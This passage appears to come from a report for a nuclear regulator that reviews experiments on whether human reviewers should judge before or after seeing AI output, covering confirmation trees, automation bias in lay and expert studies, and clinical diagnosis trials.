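| Right | Wrong | Right | Right | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Not needed | Wrong | 20 |

The tree gets 928 findings right, or 92.8%, compared with 90% for the system alone and 89.6% for a majority vote of three reviewers. It needs a second person for only 26% of the findings.

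However, the system is wrong on 100 of the 1,000 findings, and the tree corrects only 64 of them. A single reviewer who ignored the system would get 80 of those 100 right. The tree does worse because both reviewers have to be right to overrule the system. In 20 cases the first reviewer makes the same mistake as the system, so the second reviewer never sees the finding. In another 16 the first reviewer is right, but the second sides with the system.

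Correlation between the two people can also eliminate the tree's overall advantage. If the second reviewer follows the first one's thinking in 30% of cases and judges independently in the rest, accuracy falls to about 89%, slightly below the system's own. In the six datasets from *The hybrid confirmation tree*, the tree beat a three-person majority by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments, but the machine alone beat the tree in all six.

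A very accurate system would widen that gap. With two independent reviewers who are each right 80% of the time, the tree beats the system only while the system's own accuracy is below about 94%. Above that level, when both reviewers agree against the system, the system is more likely to be right. The reviewers would still catch 64% of its errors, but they would overturn more correct answers than wrong ones.

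### What happened in ten datasets

*Beyond AI advice* compares the tree with ordinary AI advice, using ten datasets from earlier experiments. The datasets contain 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people about skin cancer, colonoscopy, online reviews, deepfake videos, news headlines and rearrest. Because nobody in those experiments had used a tree, the researchers simulated it by pairing people who had judged the same case without AI and taking the second person's answer whenever the first disagreed with the AI.

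The tree was more accurate than ordinary advice in every dataset, although the gain for beer reviews was too small to matter. The pooled gain across all ten datasets was 4.45 percentage points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). In the main results, 22% to 49% of cases needed a tiebreak, but a supplementary table lists 20% for expert endoscopists.

The gain was largest for people who did poorly without AI, at 8 points, and smallest for the best performers, at 1.9 points. A regulator with experienced reviewers might therefore gain less than the average. The gain also depended on who broke the ties. Top performers did 5.6 points better in the tree than with advice when another top performer broke the ties, but 2.9 points worse when a poor performer did.

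Berger and colleagues traced the overall gain to how people handled disagreement. In 100 average cases, the AI disagreed with the person in about 34, and was right in about 21 of those and wrong in about 13. People who received advice mostly kept their own answer. They adopted right advice only 34% of the time but rejected wrong advice 80% of the time, so they got about 17 or 18 of these 34 cases right. Tiebreakers sided with a correct AI 71% of the time and rejected a wrong one 47% of the time, so they got about 21 of the 34 right.

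These percentages fit the theory that people discount advice, but they are partly estimates. In four of the ten datasets, different people judged the cases with and without AI, so the researchers had to infer how often advice changed someone's mind.

Explaining the AI's answers did not reliably solve the problem, though it might be expected to help if people discount advice because they can't see the reasons for it. Expert dermatologists were no more accurate with an explanation than with the AI's diagnosis alone. Across 16 sets of results with AI explanations, the tree was clearly better than advice in 11 and worse in three. All three came from a test of spotting fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time, so having them break ties was little better than guessing.

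### When the purpose is to catch the AI's errors

The AI was right in 77% of cases, which largely explains the tree's success. The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was right, but when the AI was wrong it was 11.89 points less accurate than advice and 17.19 points less accurate than people working alone. Compared with advice, the tree therefore produces roughly eight more correct decisions per 100 cases where the AI is right and three fewer where it is wrong. If each undetected AI error does about three times as much harm as any other mistake, the tree's advantage disappears.

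This is a serious drawback for nuclear review, because the regulator relies on the human check to find the system's mistakes. A procedure that leads reviewers to agree more often with a good system can raise overall accuracy while letting more of the system's errors through. The regulator therefore needs to measure accuracy separately for cases where the output was wrong. Seeded errors are one way to do this, because a good system may make too few real errors to provide a useful sample.

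The simple model underestimates the difficulty because it assumes that the second reviewer is as reliable on the system's errors as on other cases. In the ten datasets, tiebreakers who had not seen the AI's answers decided against its wrong ones less than half the time. The cases that misled the AI were apparently hard for people too, as in the earlier example of easy and hard flaws. People with advice had an advantage in these disagreements because they already had the right answer and only needed to keep it.

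A regulator could keep the independent judgments but change the rule for disagreements, so that an objection from either the reviewer or the system keeps a finding open. Berger and colleagues describe a similar rule for two people, known in organisational theory as a polyarchy. If the reviewer is right 80% of the time and the system 90%, on sound and flawed analyses alike, and their errors are independent, only 2% of flaws would get past both, compared with 7.2% under the tree. With the correlation of 0.19 from the earlier example, about 4% would. The rule would also raise many more false alarms. With independent errors, about 28% of sound analyses would draw an objection, compared with 7.2% under the tree, and someone would have to resolve each one.

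The simulated tiebreakers also gave only a yes-or-no answer, without seeing why the first person disagreed with the AI. An adjudicator can examine the reasons for an objection. In the battery example, the adjudicator can read the first reviewer's note about cold rooms and check the manufacturer's data. This should make a correct objection easier to recognise, although the adjudicator might also be persuaded by a mistaken one.

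### Whether reviewers can tell good output from bad

*Beyond AI advice* also separates two abilities that matter for blind-first review with later revision. One is how well people distinguish right advice from wrong, and the other is how willing they are to take any advice. The paper borrows measures of both from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise:

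d′ = z(g) − z(b)

c = −½[z(g) + z(b)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means people switch to wrong advice as readily as to right advice, and a higher d′ means better discrimination. A positive c means a general reluctance to switch. The average figures from the ten datasets, 34% good switches and 20% bad ones, give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so people could barely tell good advice from bad and were reluctant to switch in either case.

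If blind-first review only made reviewers more reluctant to switch, the regulator would catch more of the system's errors but make more mistakes in total. Reviewers with the same weak discrimination but no reluctance (c = 0) would make about 58% of the good switches and 42% of the bad ones. With the earlier accuracies of 80% for reviewers and 90% for the system, their final decisions would be right 87% of the time overall, but only 47% of the time when the system was wrong. Raising c to 0.63 would lower overall accuracy to about 85% and raise accuracy on the system's errors to 64%.

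Blind-first review would be much more attractive if it also improved discrimination. It plausibly might, because a reviewer who has already worked out how cold affects a battery has something specific to test the output against, and can see that a verdict of "conforms" doesn't account for it. Someone who has guessed the calories in a bowl of rice has no such evidence, so the judge-advisor experiments may understate how well expert review works. But a long initial analysis also gives the reviewer more reasons to defend a wrong answer.

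The reanalysis of the ten datasets cannot show which effect is stronger, because it did not compare blind-first with AI-first review. In three of the datasets, people judged each case first and then revised their answer after seeing the AI's. The tree beat this form of blind-first review by 5.8 points on rearrest, 4.6 on deepfakes and 4.7 on one of the skin cancer tasks, although the skin cancer result was too uncertain to rule out a difference of zero. The reanalysis left out a group in the rearrest experiment that saw the prediction first.

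## Experiments with lay participants

Experiments provide the comparison missing from the ten datasets by randomly assigning people to judge a case before or after seeing the automated output. Several teams have run such experiments with members of the public, whom they can recruit online for a few dollars each.

### Predicting what defendants will do

In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked 1,156 people to estimate the chance that a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or miss a court date. Each person read 40 short profiles and answered in steps of ten percentage points. One group of 200 saw a statistical model's estimate next to each profile. Another group of 186 gave their own estimate first, then saw the model's and answered again. The researchers scored each answer with a formula in which the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 otherwise:

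score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

People who judged first had an average final score of 0.782, compared with 0.774 for those who saw the model's estimate straight away. A second task, on loan defaults, gave a similar result (0.813 against 0.802). *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that judging first was the most accurate of the arrangements tested.

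Both differences were statistically significant but tiny, at no more than a twentieth of a standard deviation. The participants also had little skill of their own. Those who worked without the model scored 0.750, the same as someone who answered 50% every time. About 32% of the defendants broke the terms of release, so someone who answered 30% every time would have scored about 0.78, as much as the best group. The model alone scored 0.803. These participants had almost nothing to add to the model, unlike a safety reviewer who can recalculate a battery's capacity.

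The first group had most of its advantage over unaided people before seeing the model's estimate for each defendant. Participants' initial estimates scored 0.772, apparently because they had learned from the model's estimates for earlier defendants. However, they showed no sign of relying more on the model's better estimates. Because the model gave probabilities, the scores can't be divided neatly into cases where it was right and cases where it was wrong.

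Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2021 and found no clear effect of order. As Berger and colleagues describe it, participants predicted whether each of 40 offenders would be rearrested. They learned the true outcome for the first 14. For the rest, they saw a model's prediction either with the offender's profile or after making their own prediction.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) questions that conclusion. Its reanalysis estimated how well an ideal decision-maker could have done in each group, and the estimates differed. If one group had more to gain from the model, the two groups could have scored similarly even though one used it better. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence that order makes no difference.

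### Judging guilt from witness statements

Agudo and colleagues controlled when the output was wrong. In their first experiment, 150 people from Spain read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards either guilt or innocence. Participants rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

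One group judged each case, then saw the AI's assessment and could confirm or change it. The other group confirmed or changed the AI's assessment first, then gave their own judgment without it on the screen. The AI's assessment of the third case was wrong. In that case, 66.2% of the people who judged first were right before they saw the assessment, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it.

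That gap shows how badly a wrong output can distort a later judgment, but it compares people who had seen the output with people who had not. A fairer test of blind-first review compares the answers each group gave with the output on the screen. By then the first group had lost most of its lead. The researchers' counts for the third case are as follows.

| Answer with the wrong output on screen | Judged first | Saw output first |
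|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the witnesses (right) | 32 (43%) | 26 (34%) |
| "Medium" | 32 (43%) | 35 (46%) |
| Agreed with the AI (wrong) | 10 (14%) | 15 (20%) |

The 9-percentage-point difference in correct answers was not statistically significant. Each person saw only one wrong output, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. The counts are compatible with anything from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 25.

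Few people in either group adopted the AI's answer, and many more settled on "medium". Regulators face a similar risk. A reviewer who changes "does not conform" to "unclear" after seeing a wrong output has weakened a valid objection, even without accepting the output. A measure of over-reliance that counts only full acceptance would not count this change.

The second experiment had 260 participants, nine cases and clearer witness statements. The AI was wrong in three cases. When the witnesses in those cases pointed to innocence, people who judged first rated the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100, compared with 28 for people who had already seen the wrong output. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the ratings were 80 and 71. But with the output on the screen, 31.3% of those who had judged first were right in all three cases, compared with 29.5% of the others. These results make a gain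 of more than about 13 percentage points unlikely, so this experiment is better evidence than the first that judging first did little to improve final decisions.

In the first experiment, seeing the AI's output early helped when the output was correct. Of the people who had seen it, 63.2% were right in both cases where the AI was right, compared with 35.1% of those who had not yet seen it. The second experiment found no significant difference. These figures measure how useful the correct output was, not whether people who judged first would later have rejected it.

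The results support recording an initial assessment more strongly than they support letting the reviewer revise it alone. In the third case of the first experiment, 49 of the 74 people who judged first were right initially, but only 32 gave the right answer after seeing the AI's output. An adjudicator who received all the disagreements would have had 49 correct objections to consider. Agudo and colleagues similarly recommend that people judge first, that the AI offer a second opinion, and that another person or a committee settle any discrepancy.

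### Prompts meant to force thought

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways to make people think before accepting an output, one of which was having them judge first. They analysed answers from 199 people who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements.

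Some participants chose an answer before seeing the suggestion and could then revise it. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion or click a button to see it. The researchers compared these three designs with two that showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, one of which also warned people when the AI was uncertain.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 48% of the time with the thought-forcing designs and 64% of the time without them. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time with the designs and 8% without. People with no AI found it 49% of the time, so the designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions.

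Across all the questions, people identified the right ingredient 57% of the time with the designs and 56% without them, which was not a significant difference. Together, these averages imply that when the AI was correct, people were right about 67% of the time with the designs and about 72% without them, the trade-off that theory predicts.

Agudo and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence for judging first, but its main results pool all three designs. The researchers found no significant differences among the designs, which does not show that each one works. Only a few dozen people used each design, so the researchers could have missed a fairly large difference.

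The benefit was also clearest among people who said they enjoyed demanding mental work. They followed the wrong suggestion 77% of the time without the designs and 57% with them. Among the other participants, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The people who gained most also liked the designs less than having the answer immediately. If safety reviewers resemble them, blind-first review might produce good results for a regulator even as its staff complain about it.

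### Reading first without committing

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, tested the effect of reading order alone. They asked 289 people eight general-knowledge questions, such as the length of the Mississippi. Everyone received background information and a number that was clearly too high or too low. Half saw the number before the background, and half after.

To measure anchoring, the researchers divided the distance between a person's answer and the misleading number by the distance between the true value and that number. A result of 0 means the person repeated the misleading number, and a result of 1 means the answer was as far from that number as the true value was. The average was 0.51 when the number came first and 0.68 when the background came first, so reading the background first weakened the anchoring. The paper reports an effect size of 0.52 standard deviations, but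 its averages and spreads imply about 0.8.

In a second experiment with 175 people, the order made more difference when participants had to remember six digits than when they had to remember two. That could matter in nuclear review, where a reviewer has to keep many facts in mind. But participants never recorded an estimate before seeing the misleading number, so the experiment didn't test what committing to an answer adds. That number was also deliberately misleading, so weakening its influence could only help, whereas an AI system's output is often right and weakening its influence could cause errors.

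### Warnings, explanations and required corrections

A warning or an explanation takes much less of a reviewer's time than a blind assessment. If either worked as well, a regulator would have little reason to pay for blind-first review.

Explanations have done poorly in these experiments. In *To Trust or to Think*, people who received the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately did much worse than people with no AI on the cases the AI got wrong. Green and Chen found that explaining the model's estimates did not significantly change people's scores. They also told people the true outcome after each prediction, which lowered the average score on the defendant task from 0.774 to 0.751. Outcomes are always yes or no, and people who saw them gave more extreme estimates of risk.

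Warnings have had more mixed results. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to judge whether dark or light cells were more common in images of fictitious tissue samples. An AI's recommendation appeared with each of the 60 images and was wrong for ten, all of which showed samples with the same mixture of colours.

The first experiment involved 175 students. Those who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy misclassified 29% of the samples on which it was wrong. The rate was 20% among students who had read that the AI was right 80% of the time, and 13% among those who had read that it was wrong 20% of the time. In a second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning that AI can be biased or mistaken reduced the rate from about 30% to 17%.

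The general warning did not work as well when Vicente and Matute tried it again with 243 people. People who saw the AI's advice made errors on 32% of those samples after a warning and 35% without one, a difference that was not significant. People who worked without the AI made errors on only 4%. Warnings did not noticeably increase errors on the other samples, but most of those were so easy that a warning was unlikely to cause errors. A warning is easy to add to blind-first review, but these results give a regulator little reason to rely on it alone.

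Another remedy is to make people correct the errors they find. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment with 2,784 participants mentioned earlier. Participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Some only had to mark wrong figures as incorrect, while others also had to enter the correct value. The researchers scored answers for seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

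People who had to enter the correct value accepted more of the AI's wrong figures but rejected fewer of its right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and time on the task. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to disagree with the AI without making them better at spotting its errors.

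If a regulator's blind-first review requires reviewers to write a justification whenever they reject the automated output, some will accept wrong output to avoid the work. The nine-step procedure avoids this by requiring a new reason only when reviewers change their initial assessment.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions that people had to answer after reading an AI's work. Their task was closer to document review than the others. The 214 participants evaluated AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, based on source texts of up to 971 words. Three of the plans contained a deliberate mistake, such as a missing step. After an initial rating, some participants had to identify an assumption behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step failed, and some did both. A control group only clicked to continue.

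People who identified assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans and people who considered a failed step accepted the most, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. In a regression that adjusted for differences between participants, the question about assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than in the control group. These results offer little support for replacing an initial blind assessment with questions asked after people see the automated output, though the experiment did not compare the two directly.

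### From short tasks to safety reviews

Random assignment can show that a procedure caused a difference between groups, but it does not make the participants or their tasks resemble those in a nuclear review. Agudo and colleagues defend their use of laypeople by citing research in which laypeople and professionals used risk predictions in similar ways. This similarity may hold for predicting rearrest, which hardly anyone does well, but it is less likely to hold for a safety analysis, where a trained reviewer can find evidence that a layperson would not know to look for.

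The tasks were also short, and most put everything participants needed on one or two screens. They are therefore a better test of whether people can resist a wrong answer than of whether they search widely enough. A nuclear reviewer may never open the appendix that contradicts the output. Starting without the output could help, but an experiment that puts the relevant evidence in front of everyone would not detect this benefit.

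Judging first also can't help with a flaw that the reviewer would not have found alone. In Beck's experiment, people caught 82% of mistakes in copying digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. The missing temperature correction in the battery example is closer to that last type, because the applicant's conclusion would be wrong even if every number in the calculation were copied correctly.

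The AI systems in these experiments made errors much more often than a system that a regulator would be willing to use. The AI was wrong in about 17% of Vicente and Matute's assisted cases, 25% of those in *To Trust or to Think* and 33% of Agudo's. If a system made one error in every 100 findings, a person who checked 40 of them would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no errors. People who see an error every few minutes may stay more alert than reviewers who see one every few months.

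Agudo and colleagues noted a contrast between their results and real practice. Only 25 of the 150 people in their first experiment accepted the wrong assessment, but officials in Catalonia disagreed only 3.2% of the time with RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. The two figures are not directly comparable, because some of the predictions the officials accepted were correct. Still, only 18% of the prisoners whom RisCanvi classed as high risk reoffended, which suggests that the officials had good reasons to disagree more often.

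Long use could also weaken the independence of the initial assessment. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people continued to classify samples after the researchers switched off the AI. Those who had used it without a warning still misclassified 24% of the type of sample the AI had got wrong, compared with 6% of people who had never used it. The AI users had picked up its mistake in a session of about 13 minutes. The rate was 15% for those who had received a warning, which was not significantly lower.

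In Green and Chen's experiment, people who judged first seem to have learned from earlier outputs, which improved their estimates. A nuclear reviewer who has seen hundreds of outputs might likewise learn to check what the system checks. But if the system always checks the ageing allowance for batteries and never the room temperature, the reviewer may gradually do the same, even with the output hidden. To detect this, a regulator could give a sample of cases to reviewers who have never used the system and compare their initial assessments with those of regular users.

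## Experiments with expert reviewers

Experts might resist wrong output better than lay participants because they know what to look for. A few research teams have compared blind-first with AI-first review among doctors and veterinary radiologists. Others have only measured how much wrong output sways experts, which shows how large a problem blind-first review would have to solve.

### How far wrong output sways experts

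In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the AI. They made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

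*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports that the least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. These gaps probably overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because right suggestions may have raised accuracy. Even so, the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that had a wrong suggestion.

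An AI system can also do harm by missing something. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a more recent experiment in which radiologists read 60 mammograms, in 14 of which the AI had missed a cancer. Their median detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The radiologists also looked at those cancers less often and for less time.

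These are omission errors, and the eye movements suggest that the radiologists made them because they cut their search short, as Skitka concluded about the students in the flight simulator. Blind-first review ought to help, because a radiologist who doesn't yet know that the AI found nothing has no reason to stop looking early. But the researchers compared reading with AI to reading without it, so they did not test this.

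Experience protected radiologists better in Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*. Nine radiologists searched brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, with and without AI. When they used AI, they looked at its marks before the original images. Half of the 20 scans had at least one false mark. The three least experienced radiologists rated 63% of the falsely marked places as certainly normal without AI, but only 23% with it. For the three most experienced, the figure was 63% in both conditions.

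Two of the nine said they would feel compelled to follow up on the AI's marks for legal reasons, even when they doubted there was an aneurysm. Blind-first review can't remove that pressure, because the reviewer still has to sign a decision that contradicts the AI. It would at least record that the reviewer held the contrary view before seeing the AI's marks.

Time pressure can make wrong output more damaging. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists had limited time for half of their images. They did not give up correct answers more often on those images, but when they gave one up, their final estimate was further from the truth. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI.

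### Whether experts accept fewer flags after judging first

Riccardo Fogliato's rearrest experiment found no clear effect of order. He and his colleagues later made the same comparison with professionals in *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi et al., 2022). Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each one showed. An AI tool gave a confidence score for every finding and put a red triangle beside any that scored at least 60%.

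Eleven of the radiologists saw the scores and triangles from the start. The other eight diagnosed each image first, then clicked a button to reveal the AI's output and could revise their answers. The researchers balanced the groups by experience but do not describe the assignment as random. They had selected 24 radiologists, but five dropped out, which left the groups uneven.

When the AI flagged a finding, the AI-first group accepted it 71% of the time and the blind-first group 65%. That difference met the researchers' threshold for significance, which was looser than the usual one. A rough 95% interval calculated from their standard errors puts the blind-first group's acceptance rate between 14 percentage points lower and 2 points higher than the AI-first group's.

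A comparison of findings near the flagging threshold gave stronger evidence. A finding with a score of 59% is hardly different from one with a score of 61%, but only the second gets a red triangle. If radiologists report many more findings just above the threshold than just below it, the triangle itself must be influencing them. The estimated jump was 24 percentage points in the AI-first group and 11 in the blind-first group, a clear difference, so judging first roughly halved the triangle's influence.

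The difference between the groups nearly disappeared for findings that would need immediate medical care. The AI-first group accepted 67% of flags on these critical findings and the blind-first group 65%, compared with 76% and 65% for other findings. The researchers suggest that radiologists in both groups took more care over critical findings. This result is relevant to choosing which findings should get a blind-first review, but the evidence is weak. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing their main results, and the standard errors are large enough that the true difference on critical findings could be about 10 points.

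Accepting fewer flags is an improvement only if the rejected flags are wrong. The researchers checked this on the findings that radiologists usually agree about, where the reference answers are most reliable.

| Accuracy on findings with low expected disagreement | AI-first | Blind-first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Theory predicts this trade-off, although both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Suppose the AI was right about 94% of these findings, as it was across all findings. Out of 1,000 findings, the AI-first group would then get about 19 more right than the blind-first group where the AI was right, and two or three fewer where it was wrong. For blind-first review to be the better choice, an uncaught AI error would have to do nearly eight times as much harm as any other mistake.

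A ratio of eight is plausible for an error in a nuclear safety analysis. However, most of the AI's mistakes in this experiment were false flags, which worry a regulator less than misses, such as a system wrongly reporting "conforms". The AI's published error rates imply about 70 false flags and only 16 missed findings, so the radiologists had far more chances to make commission errors than omission errors.

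Overall accuracy is not very informative in this experiment because only about 7% of the possible findings were present. A radiologist who marked every finding absent would have scored 93%. Accuracy was 91% in the AI-first group, 90% in the blind-first group and 94% for the AI alone.

### When researchers plant the errors

Planting errors in the automated output ensures that every reviewer sees some. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: without AI, with AI, and with AI plus a heatmap of the areas that had influenced its rating. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, which made them wrong but plausible.

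In the second round, the radiologists followed the wrong rating in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) when they saw it before deciding. When they saw it after an initial read, they changed a correct rating towards the wrong one in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%). On these figures, judging first made almost no difference.

The two counts measure slightly different things. The first includes any AI-first case in which the radiologist would have chosen the wrong category without help, while the second leaves out radiologists who were already wrong before the reveal. If the researchers had counted every final decision that matched the wrong rating, the blind-first figure would have been the same or higher, so the true gap is at most 2.2 points and might favour AI-first review.

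AuntMinnieEurope's account gives no details of how the researchers decided which cases came with the AI's rating first. If the harder mammograms were mostly in one group, they could have hidden a real effect. With six radiologists, one unusually stubborn or trusting person could also have hidden it.

The heatmaps seemed to help far more than the order. With them, the two rates fell to 17.8% and 17.2%. This is surprising because explanations did little good in the lay experiments. Heatmaps may have worked better because they mark a place on the image that a radiologist can check at once, whereas an explanation in words may only restate the conclusion. But the heatmap round came last, when the radiologists were reading the same mammograms for the third time, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

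The researchers still suggest that a safer procedure may need radiologists to read the case unaided and record their impression before the AI's rating appears. Their figures give little support to the idea that this makes radiologists resist wrong ratings. But the record is useful because in those 61 cases the correct rating was already on file, and an adjudicator who compared it with the AI's could have investigated the disagreement.

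### Whether final diagnoses improve

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) measured the quality of the whole decision rather than whether experts followed a wrong flag. They cite earlier evidence that experts anchor on AI output, including *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, an experiment in which physicians thought aloud while making diagnoses with AI advice given at different times.

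Seventy American doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Each case described a real patient's history, examination and test results. The doctors had to name three possible diagnoses, give evidence for and against each, choose a final diagnosis and propose next steps. Two physicians graded each answer out of 19 points without knowing which group it came from.

The 27 doctors in the AI-first group gave the case to a customised version of GPT-4 and read its analysis before answering. The 43 in the blind-first group answered with ordinary resources such as medical databases. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its response and kept or revised what they had written. The AI also produced a table that compared its diagnoses with the doctor's and criticised each one.

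The AI-first group scored 85% on average and the blind-first group 82%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.7 points in favour of blind-first to 7.6 points in favour of AI-first. Both groups did better than doctors without AI, who scored 75%. The 75% comes from the blind-first group's initial answers, so those doctors gained about 7 points after seeing the AI's output.

The AI-first group scored 8.9% higher (95% interval 1.1% to 16%), or roughly a third of a point out of four, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which the researchers call clinically actionable decisions. This is the best evidence against blind-first review in any of the expert experiments, because these are the decisions that affect a patient.

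This result is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers tested several secondary outcomes, which makes a chance result more likely, and this test treated every case as a separate observation even though each doctor contributed about four. They also randomised whole sessions of up to five doctors instead of individuals. They describe the trial as exploratory.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that the AI was supposed to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but in the blind-first group it already had access to them. The researchers sampled 29 cases from each group and checked whether all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses also appeared in the AI's analysis. All three appeared in 48% of the blind-first cases. When they compared the same doctors' diagnoses with analyses from the AI-first group, where the AI had no access to those diagnoses,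 the figure was 3%. For next steps, the overlap was complete in 52% and 24% of cases respectively.

The blind-first doctors therefore got a second opinion that often repeated their own. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, confirmed the effect by running cases from the trial through GPT-4o with and without a doctor's answers. The share of analyses that had at least three diagnoses in common with the doctor was 8.3% without the doctor's answers and 79.4% with them.

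The same researchers then tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published cases. They gave the models a doctor's reasoning that omitted the correct diagnosis, but told them to do their own analysis. On average, the models became 5.4 percentage points less likely to include the correct diagnosis. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. A newer model would therefore have made the trial fairer, but even Gemini 3 Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, repeated 11% of the suggested next steps that expert raters had judged potentially fatal.

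A regulator can avoid the problem by generating the output before the reviewer starts, as in the nine-step procedure. Everett and colleagues tested blind-first review without that protection, so their result probably understates what a properly run version could achieve. The trial doesn't show whether adding it would close a gap of three points, or of 8.9% on the final decisions.

### What experts do after the reveal

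The veterinary radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 initial judgments after seeing the AI's output. They revised about 5% of the answers that disagreed with the AI's flags, mostly by adding a finding that only the AI had flagged. In comparison, people in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed adopted correct advice about a third of the time.

Doctors in the Everett trial were far more willing to revise their answers. After they saw the AI's output, the blind-first group's scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. Fourteen of the 43 doctors never asked the AI a further question, but all of them changed something in their answers.

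How the AI's output was revealed may explain much of this difference. The doctors read a written critique of each diagnosis and had to state whether they were keeping their answers. The radiologists saw only scores and triangles, and often spent little time on them before moving to the next image. An AI that gives its reasons is also easier to learn from than one that gives a number. A nuclear review should probably present the output more as the doctors saw it, in a table with each of the system's reasons beside the reviewer's.

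Reviewers sometimes revise an assessment without taking a second look at the evidence. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* examined why trainee radiologists changed their assessments after seeing AI output. When they changed a rating, they sometimes said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A reviewer who goes from 60% to 90% confident because the system agreed has added no evidence to the file, but a regulator that asks for reasons only when the conclusion changes would miss the shift.

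The shift in confidence can also be too large. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. The second mistake makes agreement look more reassuring than it is. Suppose a reviewer is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and the system 90%. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong on 2% of cases, and a conclusion they agree on has about a 3% chance of being wrong. If they are both wrong on 6% of cases because they rely on the same documents, that chance is about 7%.

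In Agarwal's experiment, AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance, although background information about the patient did. The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can correct their mistakes in using the predictions, most cases should go either to a person or to the AI, rather than to a person with AI help. Giving cases to the AI alone is of little use to a nuclear regulator that needs a person to answer for every safety-significant finding, but the result supports keeping the two judgments separate until an adjudicator compares them.

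Reviewers can also keep a correct assessment and still act against it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists rated breast images and recommended what to do next, sometimes with a wrong AI estimate of the risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they had rated the image correctly, they changed the recommendation to fit the AI's estimate. They gave a wrong rating but the right recommendation in only 4.3% of evaluations. A nuclear reviewer could likewise leave "capacity falls short in a cold room" in the file and recommend approval anyway. The initial assessment should therefore include the action the reviewer would take, so that an adjudicator can see whether it changes.

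Judging first may also make reviewers less likely to ask for help. Fogliato and colleagues let the radiologists say when they would want a colleague's opinion. When radiologists reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, the AI-first group wanted a second opinion 11% of the time and the blind-first group 6%. For critical findings, the rates were 22% and 9%. These figures are uncertain, partly because some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. Still, a reviewer who has reached a conclusion alone may see less need to discuss it, which is a reason to send disagreements to adjudication automatically.

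### Time and satisfaction

Judging first did not measurably slow the veterinary radiologists. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But the fastest radiologist took just over a minute and the slowest more than six, so a difference of half a minute between the groups could easily have gone undetected.

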